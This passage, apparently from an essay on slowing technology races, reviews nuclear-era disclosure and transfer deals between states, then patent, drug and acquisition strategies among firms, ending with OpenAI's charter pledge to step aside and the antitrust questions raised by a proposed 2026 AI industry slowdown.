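Most of the evidence on how disclosure and transfers work between states comes from efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments have spent decades trying to persuade one another not to build them, and historians can now read many of the records.

### The speech that ended a Soviet bluff

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that it was also ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Many Americans believed him, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. But Khrushchev was bluffing. The Soviet Union had only a handful of ICBMs and trailed the United States.

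The Soviet Union's pretence of missile strength made its position worse. Kahan and Long (1972), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, recount that Kennedy's officials could not rule out a missile gap when they took office, so they tripled the rate at which the United States built Polaris missile submarines and doubled its capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. When they learned that there was no gap, they kept to this plan as a hedge against faster Soviet production later.

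Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, told the broadcaster WGBH that officials had concluded by February or March 1961 that the missile gap favoured America. Bird writes in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that Kennedy received intelligence estimates that September showing that the supposed Soviet lead was a myth. The estimates put Soviet strength at between 10 and 25 launchers.

On 21 October 1961, Gilpatric made the American lead public in a speech to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia. According to the extracts in Time's *Our Real Strength*, he said the United States had 600 heavy bombers, many more medium bombers that could also reach the Soviet Union, and tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles of all ranges. He said the United States could do at least as much damage after a surprise Soviet attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. He added that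 the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Washington had to believe the Kremlin's boasts, a line quoted in Real Time 1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman*.

Soviet leaders already knew that they had few missiles and were behind, but they learned from Gilpatric that Washington knew it too. Khrushchev could no longer pressure the West with missiles he didn't have. He also had a new military problem because, as Kahan and Long point out, a government that could count Soviet missiles could also find them, and they had no protection against attack.

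The United States tried to make its disclosure believable. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, says NATO allies received briefings with pictures, and that Soviet spies were almost certain to learn what was in them. Two days after the speech, the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told a Communist Party congress that the threat did not frighten his country. He also accused the United States of preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Gilpatric had spoken only of striking back, but a force large enough to survive an attack and retaliate on that scale might also look large enough to strike first.

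In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986), Gilpatric said his speech was meant to show the Soviet Union that the United States would meet any threat to Berlin, and to win over NATO allies to a new defence policy. He was not trying to persuade the Soviet Union to stop building missiles. The speech made his next round of talks with European defence ministers easier. It can't explain Khrushchev's main retreat over Berlin that autumn, because Khrushchev had dropped his year-end deadline for a settlement four days before the speech.

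### Did the speech lead to Cuba?

In February 1962, according to Weapons and Warfare, Soviet commanders and missile designers told Khrushchev that he would have to wait several years for a sizeable force of reliable ICBMs. Missiles in Cuba would threaten American cities sooner, because the Soviet Union already had plenty of shorter-range missiles that could reach them from there. Deploying these missiles in Cuba would double the number of warheads that Soviet ballistic missiles could deliver against the United States.

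Kahan and Long think that this was Khrushchev's main motive, and wrote in 1972 that most other analysts agreed. If so, news of the gap led the weaker side to take a dangerous short cut. Daniel Ellsberg, a defence analyst who worked on the speech, later accepted some of the blame for "greasing the skids" towards the crisis, according to a note accompanying *The Roswell Gilpatric Speech, 1961* (2022), an extract from his memoir. Khrushchev seems to have thought the risk was small. Air Force Magazine (2012) quotes him assuring Che Guevara in July 1962 that there would be "no big reaction from the US side".

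Two other historians, Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, found the "seeds" of the crisis in the Cuban revolution, according to Literary Hub's *What We Still Don't Know About the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The United States had backed a failed invasion at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, and Fidel Castro's government feared another. Khrushchev said throughout the crisis that he wanted to protect Cuba, and he offered to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade. He may also have wanted to respond to the American missiles in Turkey or repair his standing in the Kremlin. He was also facing a diplomatic defeat over Berlin, according to lecture notes from UC San Diego.

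A speech by Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, in June 1962 could not have caused the Soviet Union to send missiles to Cuba, because the Soviet leadership had approved the deployment in May. Kahan and Long list the speech among several American statements that alarmed the Soviet Union. In it, McNamara said that in a nuclear war the United States would aim at military targets and spare cities.

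The effect of Gilpatric's speech is harder to separate from the effect of the gap he was describing. Without the speech, the Soviet Union would still have been far behind, and American production would still have been rising. The speech made a difference only if Khrushchev would have accepted being weaker as long as others thought him strong. That is possible, since he had gained a good deal diplomatically from missiles he didn't have, but no record of his deliberations shows whether he would have.

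The same difficulty arises with the Soviet build-up that followed. The Soviet Union had a few dozen ICBMs at the time of the crisis and about 1,500 by the early 1970s, more than the United States. Many accounts blame the humiliation in Cuba, citing a Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, who told an American negotiator that his country would never let this happen again. However, the Soviet government had ordered development of the R-36, one of the main missiles in that build-up, in April 1962, six months before the crisis. The retreat from Cuba may have enlarged the programme, but it did not start it. The order came after Gilpatric's speech, but also after a year of rapid American construction, which gave the Soviet Union the same reason to build.

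### How two near equals opened their laboratories

In the 1970s, Argentina and Brazil competed for influence in South America, and both had military governments and ambitious nuclear programmes. They secretly worked on enriching uranium, which can produce either fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Both considered the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory and refused to join it. Argentina was somewhat ahead, but neither had a bomb, and historians disagree about how seriously either wanted one.

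They revealed their programmes in stages:

- In November 1983, Argentina announced that it could enrich uranium at Pilcaniyeu, a plant in Patagonia that it had kept secret. Its president wrote to Brazil's president before telling the public.
- In November 1985, the first civilian presidents after military rule, Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil, met at Foz do Iguaçu and set up a joint group on nuclear policy.
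- In July 1987, Alfonsín took Sarney to Pilcaniyeu.
- In September 1987, Brazil announced that it too could enrich uranium, after telling Argentina first. Alfonsín visited the Brazilian plant at Iperó the following April.
- In July 1991, the two countries agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created a joint inspection agency, known as ABACC. That December they also accepted inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

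The visits were convincing evidence of what each side had, because a country that couldn't enrich uranium would have struggled to fake a working plant in front of the other's scientists. They also made it harder for either side to reveal nothing. After Sarney toured Pilcaniyeu, Argentina would have had reason to suspect the worst if Brazil had shown nothing in return.

But a tour of one plant can't rule out the existence of another. Only regular inspections could address that worry, and these began after six years of smaller steps. Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's sites, so each learns about the other's programme first-hand. What inspectors learn is much less threatening when neither government is planning an attack.

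In some of the contest models described earlier, learning that a rival is close makes both sides try harder. That did not happen with Argentina and Brazil, probably because the stakes were low. The two governments had settled a long dispute over dams on the Paraná River in 1979, and Brazil had been sympathetic to Argentina during its 1982 war with Britain over the Falkland Islands. Both were also short of money.

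Some accounts give most of the credit for ending the nuclear race between Argentina and Brazil to the return of civilian rule. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015), which draws on interviews with many of the officials involved, traces the change back to the generals, who had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. If the two countries had already stopped fearing each other under military rule, openness confirmed the end of their race more than it caused it. Openness may still have prevented a new race, because an enrichment plant discovered by spies in 1987 would have been more alarming than one announced by the neighbour's president.

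### An offer that Gorbachev did not believe

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme to develop a shield against nuclear missiles. The United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union in the computers and sensors such a shield would need. Soviet leaders feared that a country with a working shield could attack without risking retaliation.

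Reagan responded by offering to share the missile defences with the Soviets. In a July 1986 letter to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, he proposed a treaty under which a side that wanted to deploy such defences would first offer to share their benefits and to eliminate ballistic missiles. He repeated the offer that October at their summit in Reykjavik, where the two leaders nearly agreed to abolish most or all of their nuclear weapons.

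Gorbachev replied that he couldn't take the idea seriously when the United States wouldn't even sell his country oil equipment, machine tools or dairy machinery. Reagan insisted that he meant it, and by most accounts he did. The summit ended without agreement because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI research to the laboratory for ten years and Reagan refused.

Gorbachev had good reasons for doubt even if he trusted Reagan. The United States was promising to share the shield after it had won the race, when the Soviet Union would have nothing left to bargain with. Reagan would leave office in January 1989, long before anyone could build the shield, and many of his officials opposed sharing it. A later president would also have had a strong reason to refuse, since an adversary that understood the shield could work out how to get through it.

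A smaller transfer might have persuaded him more than a bigger promise. If the United States had begun by selling the machine tools, it would have given something up immediately and shown that it could get its own officials and Congress to approve such a decision. Argentina and Brazil built trust this way, though they had much less to lose at each step.

Even a credible offer probably would not have been enough. The side that built the shield first would have been protected while the other waited, and Soviet officials also worried that the technology could be used to attack from space. In February 1987, Gorbachev dropped his demand that any deal on intermediate-range missiles include limits on SDI, and the two sides signed a treaty on those missiles that December.

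Drawing on Soviet documents, Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) concludes that SDI contributed little to ending the Cold War. Admirers of the programme argue that Gorbachev agreed to terms because he feared a race the Soviet Union couldn't afford. But Soviet scientists had advised that they could defeat a shield for much less than it would cost to build, for example with decoys. On this view, the Soviet Union stopped worrying because it had found a cheap countermeasure, and neither the disclosure of American strength nor the promised transfer had much to do with it.

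### What non-nuclear states got for signing

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. By 2000 it had 187 parties, more than any other arms control agreement, according to the U.S. Department of State's *NPT Article IV* (2000). The treaty recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons.

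*The IAEA Solution*, which models technology sharing, presents the treaty as a real example of such a deal. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Other governments objected that this would permanently divide the world into countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. The objectors included several countries that American intelligence had judged in 1958 to be capable of building a bomb within a decade.

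From the second half of 1967, the superpowers revised their draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article IV of the final text commits all members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful nuclear uses. Article III requires that inspections avoid hampering members' economic development. Stafford and Trager see their Goldilocks effect in this history, arguing that the superpowers made concessions because some countries were close to a bomb, and that most countries accepted the terms because they weren't too close.

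In a 2014 article, the historian Dane Swango rejects the idea that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty traded aid for restraint. He argues that when the United States ratified the treaty, it had not committed itself to helping states that gave up nuclear weapons. It was also willing to share nuclear technology with some states that stayed outside the treaty, so this help was not a reward for signing.

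Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was essential for winning support for the treaty, whatever Washington intended. They quote Swango's own remark that non-aligned states and the superpowers' allies said they could not accept a discriminatory system unless they received something in exchange. This shows that those governments wanted a better deal, but not that they would have built bombs without one, which is the threat a laggard needs in the model.

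After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most major suppliers began to require recipients of nuclear aid to join non-proliferation agreements. Swango's objection is therefore strongest for the treaty's early years.

The nuclear powers also promised, in Article VI, to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. An article from the Council of American Ambassadors calls this part of the treaty's basic bargain and says the nuclear powers never really delivered it. In 1995, the other members lost some of their leverage to press for disarmament when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. It originally ran for 25 years, so they could have threatened to let it lapse or to extend it only for short periods.

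Civilian help was only part of what kept countries from building bombs. West Germany and Japan could have built them, but might have lost American protection by doing so. In 1976, South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium after American officials warned that the plant would endanger the alliance. Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, concludes from several cases that such pressure may require Washington to take risks, because the other government has to believe that the whole relationship is in question.

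Stafford and Trager also cite Ukraine as a country that nuclear aid persuaded not to keep nuclear weapons. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for fuel for its power stations and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. The fuel arrived, but Russia broke its promise, seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of the country in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of the warheads, so it is unclear how well they would have protected it, but by 2014 it had no comparable threat to hold Russia to its promise.

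### Does civilian nuclear help spread weapons?

The knowledge needed to run a reactor can also help a country build a bomb. In 1955, Canada agreed to supply India with a 40-megawatt research reactor, and the United States provided 21 tons of heavy water for it the following year. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, the reactor's design was ideal for producing weapons-grade plutonium. India used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear test. It had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion.

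In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that had received such help were more likely to start a nuclear weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they faced military threats. He found a link even for help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists. He also found that countries in the NPT were less likely to start a programme.

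Matthew Kroenig, in *Importing the Bomb* (2009), counted only the most sensitive nuclear assistance: help with weapon design, weapons-grade material, and plants that could make it. He found that recipients were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager cite this finding, along with Fuhrmann's work, as evidence about civilian assistance, but an enrichment plant gives a country much more than a research reactor does.

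Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar association in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), which examines the International Atomic Energy Agency's projects to help members with peaceful nuclear technology. Countries that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to reprocessing used fuel, were more likely to have weapons programmes.

None of these findings proves that nuclear help causes countries to seek weapons, because a government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for reactors and training. Statistical controls can account for threats and wealth, but not fully for an ambition a government hides. The figures on completed weapons are also fragile, since only ten countries have ever built them, and the first did so before any civilian nuclear trade existed.

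*Supply to Deny* (Rebecca Gibbons, 2020) finds that the prospect of civilian nuclear technology persuaded some countries to join the NPT, because most major suppliers made membership a condition of supply after 1974.

Her finding is compatible with the others. Suppose a country has a 10% chance of starting a weapons programme, nuclear help raises this chance by half, and joining the treaty cuts it by half. Help without conditions would raise the chance to 15%, while help that requires membership would lower it to 7.5%. The treaty's real effect is harder to measure, because the countries most willing to join may be those that never wanted a bomb. Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to allow for this in a 2016 study and still found that membership made a weapons programme less likely.

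The type of aid also affects how much leverage the supplier keeps. A power station that runs on imported fuel leaves the recipient dependent on deliveries year after year, while a plant that makes the fuel ends that dependence and brings the recipient closer to a bomb.

### Reactors for North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but in the early 1990s inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods, containing enough plutonium for around five bombs, from its reactor at Yongbyon. The United States considered bombing the site. After former president Jimmy Carter visited North Korea, the two governments negotiated the Agreed Framework, which they signed on 21 October 1994.

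| What the two sides promised | What happened |
|---|---|
| North Korea would freeze its reactor and its plutonium plant, and stop building two larger reactors | The freeze held under inspection until December 2002 |
| An international consortium would supply two light-water reactors, with a target date of 2003 | Builders poured the first concrete in August 2002, and the consortium ended the project in 2006 |
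| The United States would arrange 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first new reactor was running | Oil arrived, often late, until November 2002 |
| North Korea would account fully for its past plutonium before key nuclear parts of the new reactors arrived | It never did |
| The two governments would move towards normal relations | Washington eased some sanctions, mainly in 2000, but neither side opened the planned liaison offices |

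The agreement was designed to protect each side from the other. Light-water reactors are less convenient for making bomb material than the ones North Korea was giving up, and it would have had to import their fuel. The oil came in instalments, which the United States could stop. The agreement let North Korea keep its old reactors until the new ones were nearly complete, so it could restart its programme if the deliveries ended.

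But the largest concessions came late and depended on each other. North Korea had to disclose its past nuclear activity before it received key parts for the new reactors, and it had to dismantle its old reactors before the second new one was finished. So each side could put off its hardest steps while it waited for better evidence that the other would go through with the deal.

In October 2002, American officials told North Korea that they knew of its secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. The consortium stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and extracted the plutonium from the stored fuel rods. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

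Critics of the agreement conclude that North Korea took the oil and cheated. North Korea did obtain enrichment equipment from the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan in the late 1990s, and in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant. Defenders of the agreement point out that the United States was also slow to deliver. Less than three weeks after the signing, the Republicans, many of whom opposed the deal, won control of Congress, which had to approve the money for the oil each year. In January 2002, President George W. Bush named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil". North Korea may have pursued enrichment as insurance because the United States seemed likely to back out.

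Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory who saw the plant in 2010, argues in *Hinge Points* (2023) that ending the agreement was a serious mistake. Washington gave up a working freeze on plutonium in response to an enrichment programme that was still years from producing a bomb.

Because of the freeze, North Korea never completed the two larger reactors, which could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. The agreement did not stop North Korea from becoming a nuclear power, but it delayed this by several years and left the country with much less plutonium than it would otherwise have had.

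### Why a lock was easier to share

The United States has also helped rivals make their nuclear weapons safer without asking for anything in return. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that whether it helped or held back depended mainly on how complex the technology was.

Around 1960, American laboratories developed a coded lock, called a permissive action link, that prevents anyone without the code from detonating a nuclear weapon. In December 1962, John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, described the idea publicly, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy it. The idea was most of what Soviet engineers needed to build an early lock. They could design their own without learning how an American warhead worked or showing Americans one of theirs.

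Later locks were much harder to share, because designers built them deep into the weapon. To help a rival fit one, American engineers would have had to explain parts of their own warheads or learn about the rival's. Engineers also can't easily write down much of the necessary skill, which comes from experience, so they have to work side by side. The recipient might reasonably fear that the lock contained a hidden switch, and the donor might reasonably fear that its advice would make the weapon more effective as well as safer.

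Ding argues that two sides can still share complex technology across such a divide if their scientists have already learned to work together and know what they must not discuss. American and Russian weapons scientists had begun to do so before the Soviet Union collapsed, and in the 1990s they cooperated closely on securing Russian nuclear material.

Cooperation with China was more limited. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that when contacts resumed in the 1970s, the United States was the leader in nuclear science and China was a latecomer eager to learn. In the 1990s, the United States declined to help China with advanced locks for nuclear weapons. Exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories stopped at the end of the decade, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

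Suspicion of China, rather than complexity, could explain the refusal, since the accusation would have made even a simple device difficult to share. Yet the United States had helped the Soviet Union with the simple lock two months after the Cuban missile crisis, when relations were hardly better. That comparison favours Ding's account, although it rests on a few decisions by different governments.

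Less sensitive work with China resumed later. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a programme that ran from 2014 to 2020 and covered subjects including security against nuclear terrorism. In 2016 the United States and China opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation there, according to NTI (2026), but NTI helped hold an unofficial meeting of experts at the centre in July 2026.

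None of these transfers depended on a promise. The United States gained from a safer Soviet arsenal as soon as the Soviet Union had locks, whether or not it did anything else in return. A leader can make such a transfer even to a rival it doesn't trust, but it can't trade the technology for restraint, because it would want the rival to have the technology anyway. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws the further lesson from the locks that a record of contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation.

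### What a handful of cases can show

Historians know most about the disclosures and deals that ended in a crisis. Successful disclosures are harder to identify than failed ones because a government that abandoned its plans after seeing a rival's strength may have left no record of what it would otherwise have done.

The two kinds of nuclear deal also involved different kinds of countries. Washington negotiated the Agreed Framework with North Korea because North Korea was close to a bomb and determined to get one, so almost any agreement with it was likely to fail. Most members of the NPT had little interest in a bomb and would probably have gone without one under almost any treaty. Simply comparing the outcomes would therefore understate the effect of the Agreed Framework and overstate that of the NPT.

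A single case can still disprove a sweeping claim. The eight-year freeze at Yongbyon shows that a determined rival will sometimes accept aid in exchange for restraint, and the disclosure of Pilcaniyeu shows that a government can reveal a secret programme without setting off a race. Documents can also help explain why a decision-maker acted, as the Reykjavik records do by showing Gorbachev's doubts, but they are much less useful for judging how often the same reasons would be decisive elsewhere.

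Apart from Reagan's missile shield, these cases concern technology that already existed and was still valuable to latecomers, so they are a weaker guide to races in which the winner can shut everyone else out.

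## Can competing firms make such deals?

Firms can take each other to court, which is one advantage they have over states. In the opening example, a laggard that has already received 30 still gains 20 by racing, so the leader won't pay in advance. A contract that required the laggard to return the 30 if it raced would solve this, because the laggard would then end up with 20 if it raced and 30 if it didn't.

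Competition (antitrust) law often forbids a firm from paying a rival not to compete, and courts don't enforce unlawful contracts. Two firms that make a forbidden deal therefore have to rely on each other's word, as two governments would, and regulators or customers can sue them both. Disclosure raises fewer legal problems, since a firm can usually publish its own results without anyone's permission.

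### When firms publish half-finished research

Suppose two firms each do research that produces an intermediate result, such as a prototype, and then decide whether to pay for development. The leader gets its result first and can publish it or keep it secret. Publishing shows the rival that the leader is continuing, which may make the rival quit, but it also gives the rival some of the leader's knowledge. Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, works out which effect is larger.

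Let x be the quality of a firm's result, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If only one firm develops its product, the product is worth (1 + x)/2 to it on average. If both do, competition reduces this to a fraction α. With a development cost of c, a firm that knows its rival is continuing will develop only if

α × (1 + x) / 2 ≥ c.

When α is 0.6 and c is 0.45, the follower needs a result of at least 0.5 to stay in against a leader that is continuing. It would stay in with any result if it knew the leader had quit. Suppose a published result lets a weaker follower close half the difference in quality. If the leader publishes a result of 0.6, a follower with at least 0.4 can reach 0.5, so the follower stays in 60% of the time. If the leader publishes a result of 0.9, a follower with at least 0.1 can reach 0.5, so the follower stays in 90% of the time.

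In one equilibrium with these values, a follower that sees nothing published keeps competing about 83% of the time, because it can't tell whether the leader has quit or is working in secret. The leader therefore does better to publish a result of 0.6 but hide one of 0.9. It abandons the project if its result is below 0.125, publishes results between 0.125 and about 0.83, and keeps higher ones secret.

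The leader chooses differently at other levels of development cost and competition. If development is cheap and competition isn't too strong, nothing will make the follower quit, so the leader doesn't publish. If development is very expensive, publication always drives the follower out, and there is an equilibrium in which the leader publishes whenever it continues. With strong competition and moderate costs, the follower already assumes that a silent leader is continuing, so publication would only help the follower. The journal version, Gill (2008), finds that a leader with low development costs can also deter its rival without publishing.

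Whether a firm discloses a success can also depend on when it succeeds. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms that don't know whether the first stage of a project is possible. A firm that solves it can publish and collect a reward for the discovery, but its rival can then start on the second stage too. A firm that succeeds early publishes, because its rival has plenty of time to find the same solution and claim half the reward. A firm that succeeds late hides its success, because its rival is close to giving up and publication would prove that the problem is solvable and supply the solution.

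In their numerical example, the first stage has an 80% chance of being possible, and if it is, one firm would take a year on average to solve it. Research costs 0.8 a year, and the reward is 1 for the first stage and 0.2 for the second. Under these assumptions, a firm publishes a solution it finds in roughly the first five weeks and hides one it finds later. It quits around week 15 if it has found nothing.

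Secrecy makes both firms give up too soon, because each worries that the other has already succeeded. If the first stage is possible, the two firms together have a 44% chance of solving it before they quit, while a firm working alone would keep going long enough to have a 50% chance. When research costs only 0.2 a year, two firms do very slightly better than one.

Announcing a success can keep a rival in the race by easing its doubts that the technology is possible, as in Bimpikis and colleagues' model. This matters less once several firms sell early versions of the technology, because few rivals will still have those doubts.

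### Publishing to block a patent

A patent office grants a patent only for an invention that goes far enough beyond what is already public. Suppose an engine must be 10 points more efficient than any published design to qualify. The best published design is at 0, the laggard is at 5, and the leader is at 11 and about to file. If the laggard publishes its design first, the leader will need to reach 15. This gives the laggard time to overtake the leader, but it has to give away its work.

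Baker and Mezzetti (2005), in *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race*, model firms that publish findings while still hoping to win the patent. In their model, a firm publishes when it gains more from a longer race than it loses by raising the standard it must meet. Parchomovsky's *Publish or Perish* (2000) argues that the possibility of such publication is a reason to doubt models in which the loser of a patent race simply drops out.

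Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000) show in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System* that a leader may publish to reduce what its rival can expect to win, and so encourage the rival to quit. They also consider a private bargain in which the laggard agrees not to publish and the eventual patent holder gives it a licence on good terms. The licence is a transfer in return for restraint, but the laggard gives up only publishing, which is a way of obstructing the leader.

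Some evidence suggests that firms use these strategies. Gill reports Baker and Mezzetti's calculation that one in six patents issued to IBM between 1996 and 2001 cited IBM's own earlier disclosures in its technical bulletin. He also cites a study in which 60% of 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995 reached the market at least six months after the announcement. Competitors accused Microsoft of announcing software it hadn't yet developed. Early announcements can also persuade customers to wait instead of buying from someone else, so they aren't always aimed at a rival's researchers.

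The best evidence on the effects of disclosure comes from a change in American law, under which patent applications are published by default 18 months after filing. *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* finds that this change reduced duplicated research in both the American and European patent systems, which suggests that rivals stop repeating work once they learn that someone else has done it. But the law required this disclosure, and the inventions were mostly complete, so the finding doesn't show that a leader would choose to publish in the middle of a race.

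### Why drug companies pay their rivals

A company that wants to sell a generic copy of a patented drug may argue that the patent is invalid. The patent holder sues, and sometimes settles by paying the generic company to stay off the market until an agreed date, an arrangement critics call pay-for-delay.

Suppose the patent holder earns 100 a year from the drug. If the generic enters, prices fall, and the patent holder earns 40 and the generic company 20. Both companies are therefore better off if the patent holder pays the generic company between 20 and 60 a year to stay out. Their combined gain is the 40 a year that patients and insurers would have saved if the generic had entered, whereas in the opening example the gain came from the 20 that the laggard no longer spent on research.

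In 2010 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce American antitrust law, estimated that such deals would cost American consumers $3.5 billion a year. They found that generic drugs reached the market nearly 17 months later on average under settlements that included a payment than under those that did not.

The Supreme Court considered these deals in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013). Solvay, which sold the testosterone gel AndroGel, had agreed to pay several generic companies, and they had agreed to stay out of the market until 2015. Lower courts had allowed the deal because the patent lasted until 2021, so the generics would still enter more than five years early. The Supreme Court disagreed, ruling five to three that such a payment can break antitrust law even if the delay doesn't outlast the patent. But it declined to presume such payments illegal, so courts must weigh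 each deal's effects on competition.

The Court also reasoned that a large, unexplained payment suggests that the patent holder doubts its own patent. Similarly, in the opening example, offering the laggard a large sum to quit reveals that the gap is small.

### Buying the laggard or licensing to it

A leader can instead buy the weaker firm outright. It then controls the firm's laboratories and patents and doesn't need to trust a promise to stop racing, although the researchers can still resign and start again elsewhere.

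Some buyers close down what they buy. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma followed thousands of drug projects and found that development was less likely to continue after an acquisition if the buyer already had a competing product. They estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were meant to prevent future competition. Buyers with a similar drug might also drop more projects because they recognise bad ones sooner. But acquisitions by these buyers were unusually common just below the size at which companies must notify the authorities, which suggests that some wanted to avoid attention.

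Licences can have a similar effect. In 2013 the drug company Questcor bought the American rights to Synacthen, a possible competitor to its own expensive drug, Acthar. The FTC alleged that Questcor did this to keep the drug away from other bidders that planned to develop it. Questcor's new owner settled the case in 2017 for $100 million and agreed to license Synacthen to another company. A licence from the leader to the laggard is usually easier to defend because it lets the laggard sell something it couldn't have sold before, but it also gives the laggard less reason to do its own research.

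In AI, the clearest example combined a licence with hiring. In March 2024 Microsoft recruited most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller developer, and reportedly paid about $650 million, most of it for a licence to Inflection's models. Inflection then turned from building a leading chatbot to serving business customers. Britain's competition authority examined the arrangement as a merger and cleared it that September.

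Merger law limits the usefulness of buying out a rival. Regulators are more likely to let the leader buy a distant laggard than a close competitor, but the close competitor's exit is worth more to the leader.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI offered to leave the race without payment. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if that project came close to building AGI first. OpenAI was concerned that the late stages of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions.

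OpenAI might keep this promise because, according to its charter, it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve the same outcome. A laggard that really felt this way would have very little at stake in the race and would need little persuasion to stop. But OpenAI was a nonprofit when it published the charter, and it has since acquired investors who would lose money if it stepped aside.

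The wording also leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. OpenAI would work out the details "in case-by-case agreements", and a better-than-even chance of success within two years is only a "typical" trigger. OpenAI names nobody else to decide whether a rival is safety-conscious or close enough to success, and nobody to enforce the promise. The rival would have to reveal its progress to prove that it qualified. If OpenAI then put the rival's chance of success at 40%, OpenAI could keep competing and use what it had learned.

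Such an agreement could also violate competition law. OpenAI is free to leave the race on its own, but a contract with a rival to stop competing is the kind of agreement antitrust law treats most strictly. The two firms would probably have to present it as a merger or a joint research venture, and regulators could object to either.

The promise's current status is unclear. In April 2026 OpenAI's CEO, Altman, set out five principles for the company in *Our principles*. Stepping aside for another project is not among them, as Euronews (2026) reported. He wrote only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also promised to be transparent about changes to the company's principles, but did not mention the old commitment. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026,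 and that month OpenAI's public policy agenda (2026) named the five new principles as the guide to its work. Because OpenAI has neither withdrawn the promise nor repeated it, a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

### Would a joint slowdown break the law?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI firms to slow down. One of his proposals was that leading firms in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on development. These could cover the computing power firms use in training, or their use of AI to improve AI. He asked the American government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day.

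Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots filed a proposed class action against all four firms (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). They accept that each company may slow down by itself, but argue that an agreement to do so would give subscribers less for their money. CBS News quotes their view that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The plaintiffs still have to show that a series of public statements amounted to an agreement.

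The main American law on such agreements is the Sherman Act of 1890. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *AI Pacing Agreements*, explains that courts can judge an agreement to slow down in two ways. If its only purpose is to restrict output, it is illegal whatever the motive. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, judges weigh its benefits to competition against its harms. Firms therefore take much less risk by researching safety together and each setting their own pace than by agreeing on a pace. An existing law on joint research ventures gives firms only partial protection.

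Even the more lenient method may not count safety as a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether that was true, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. But David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements between AI firms to prevent a catastrophe eventually increase output and that the law already protects them, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*.

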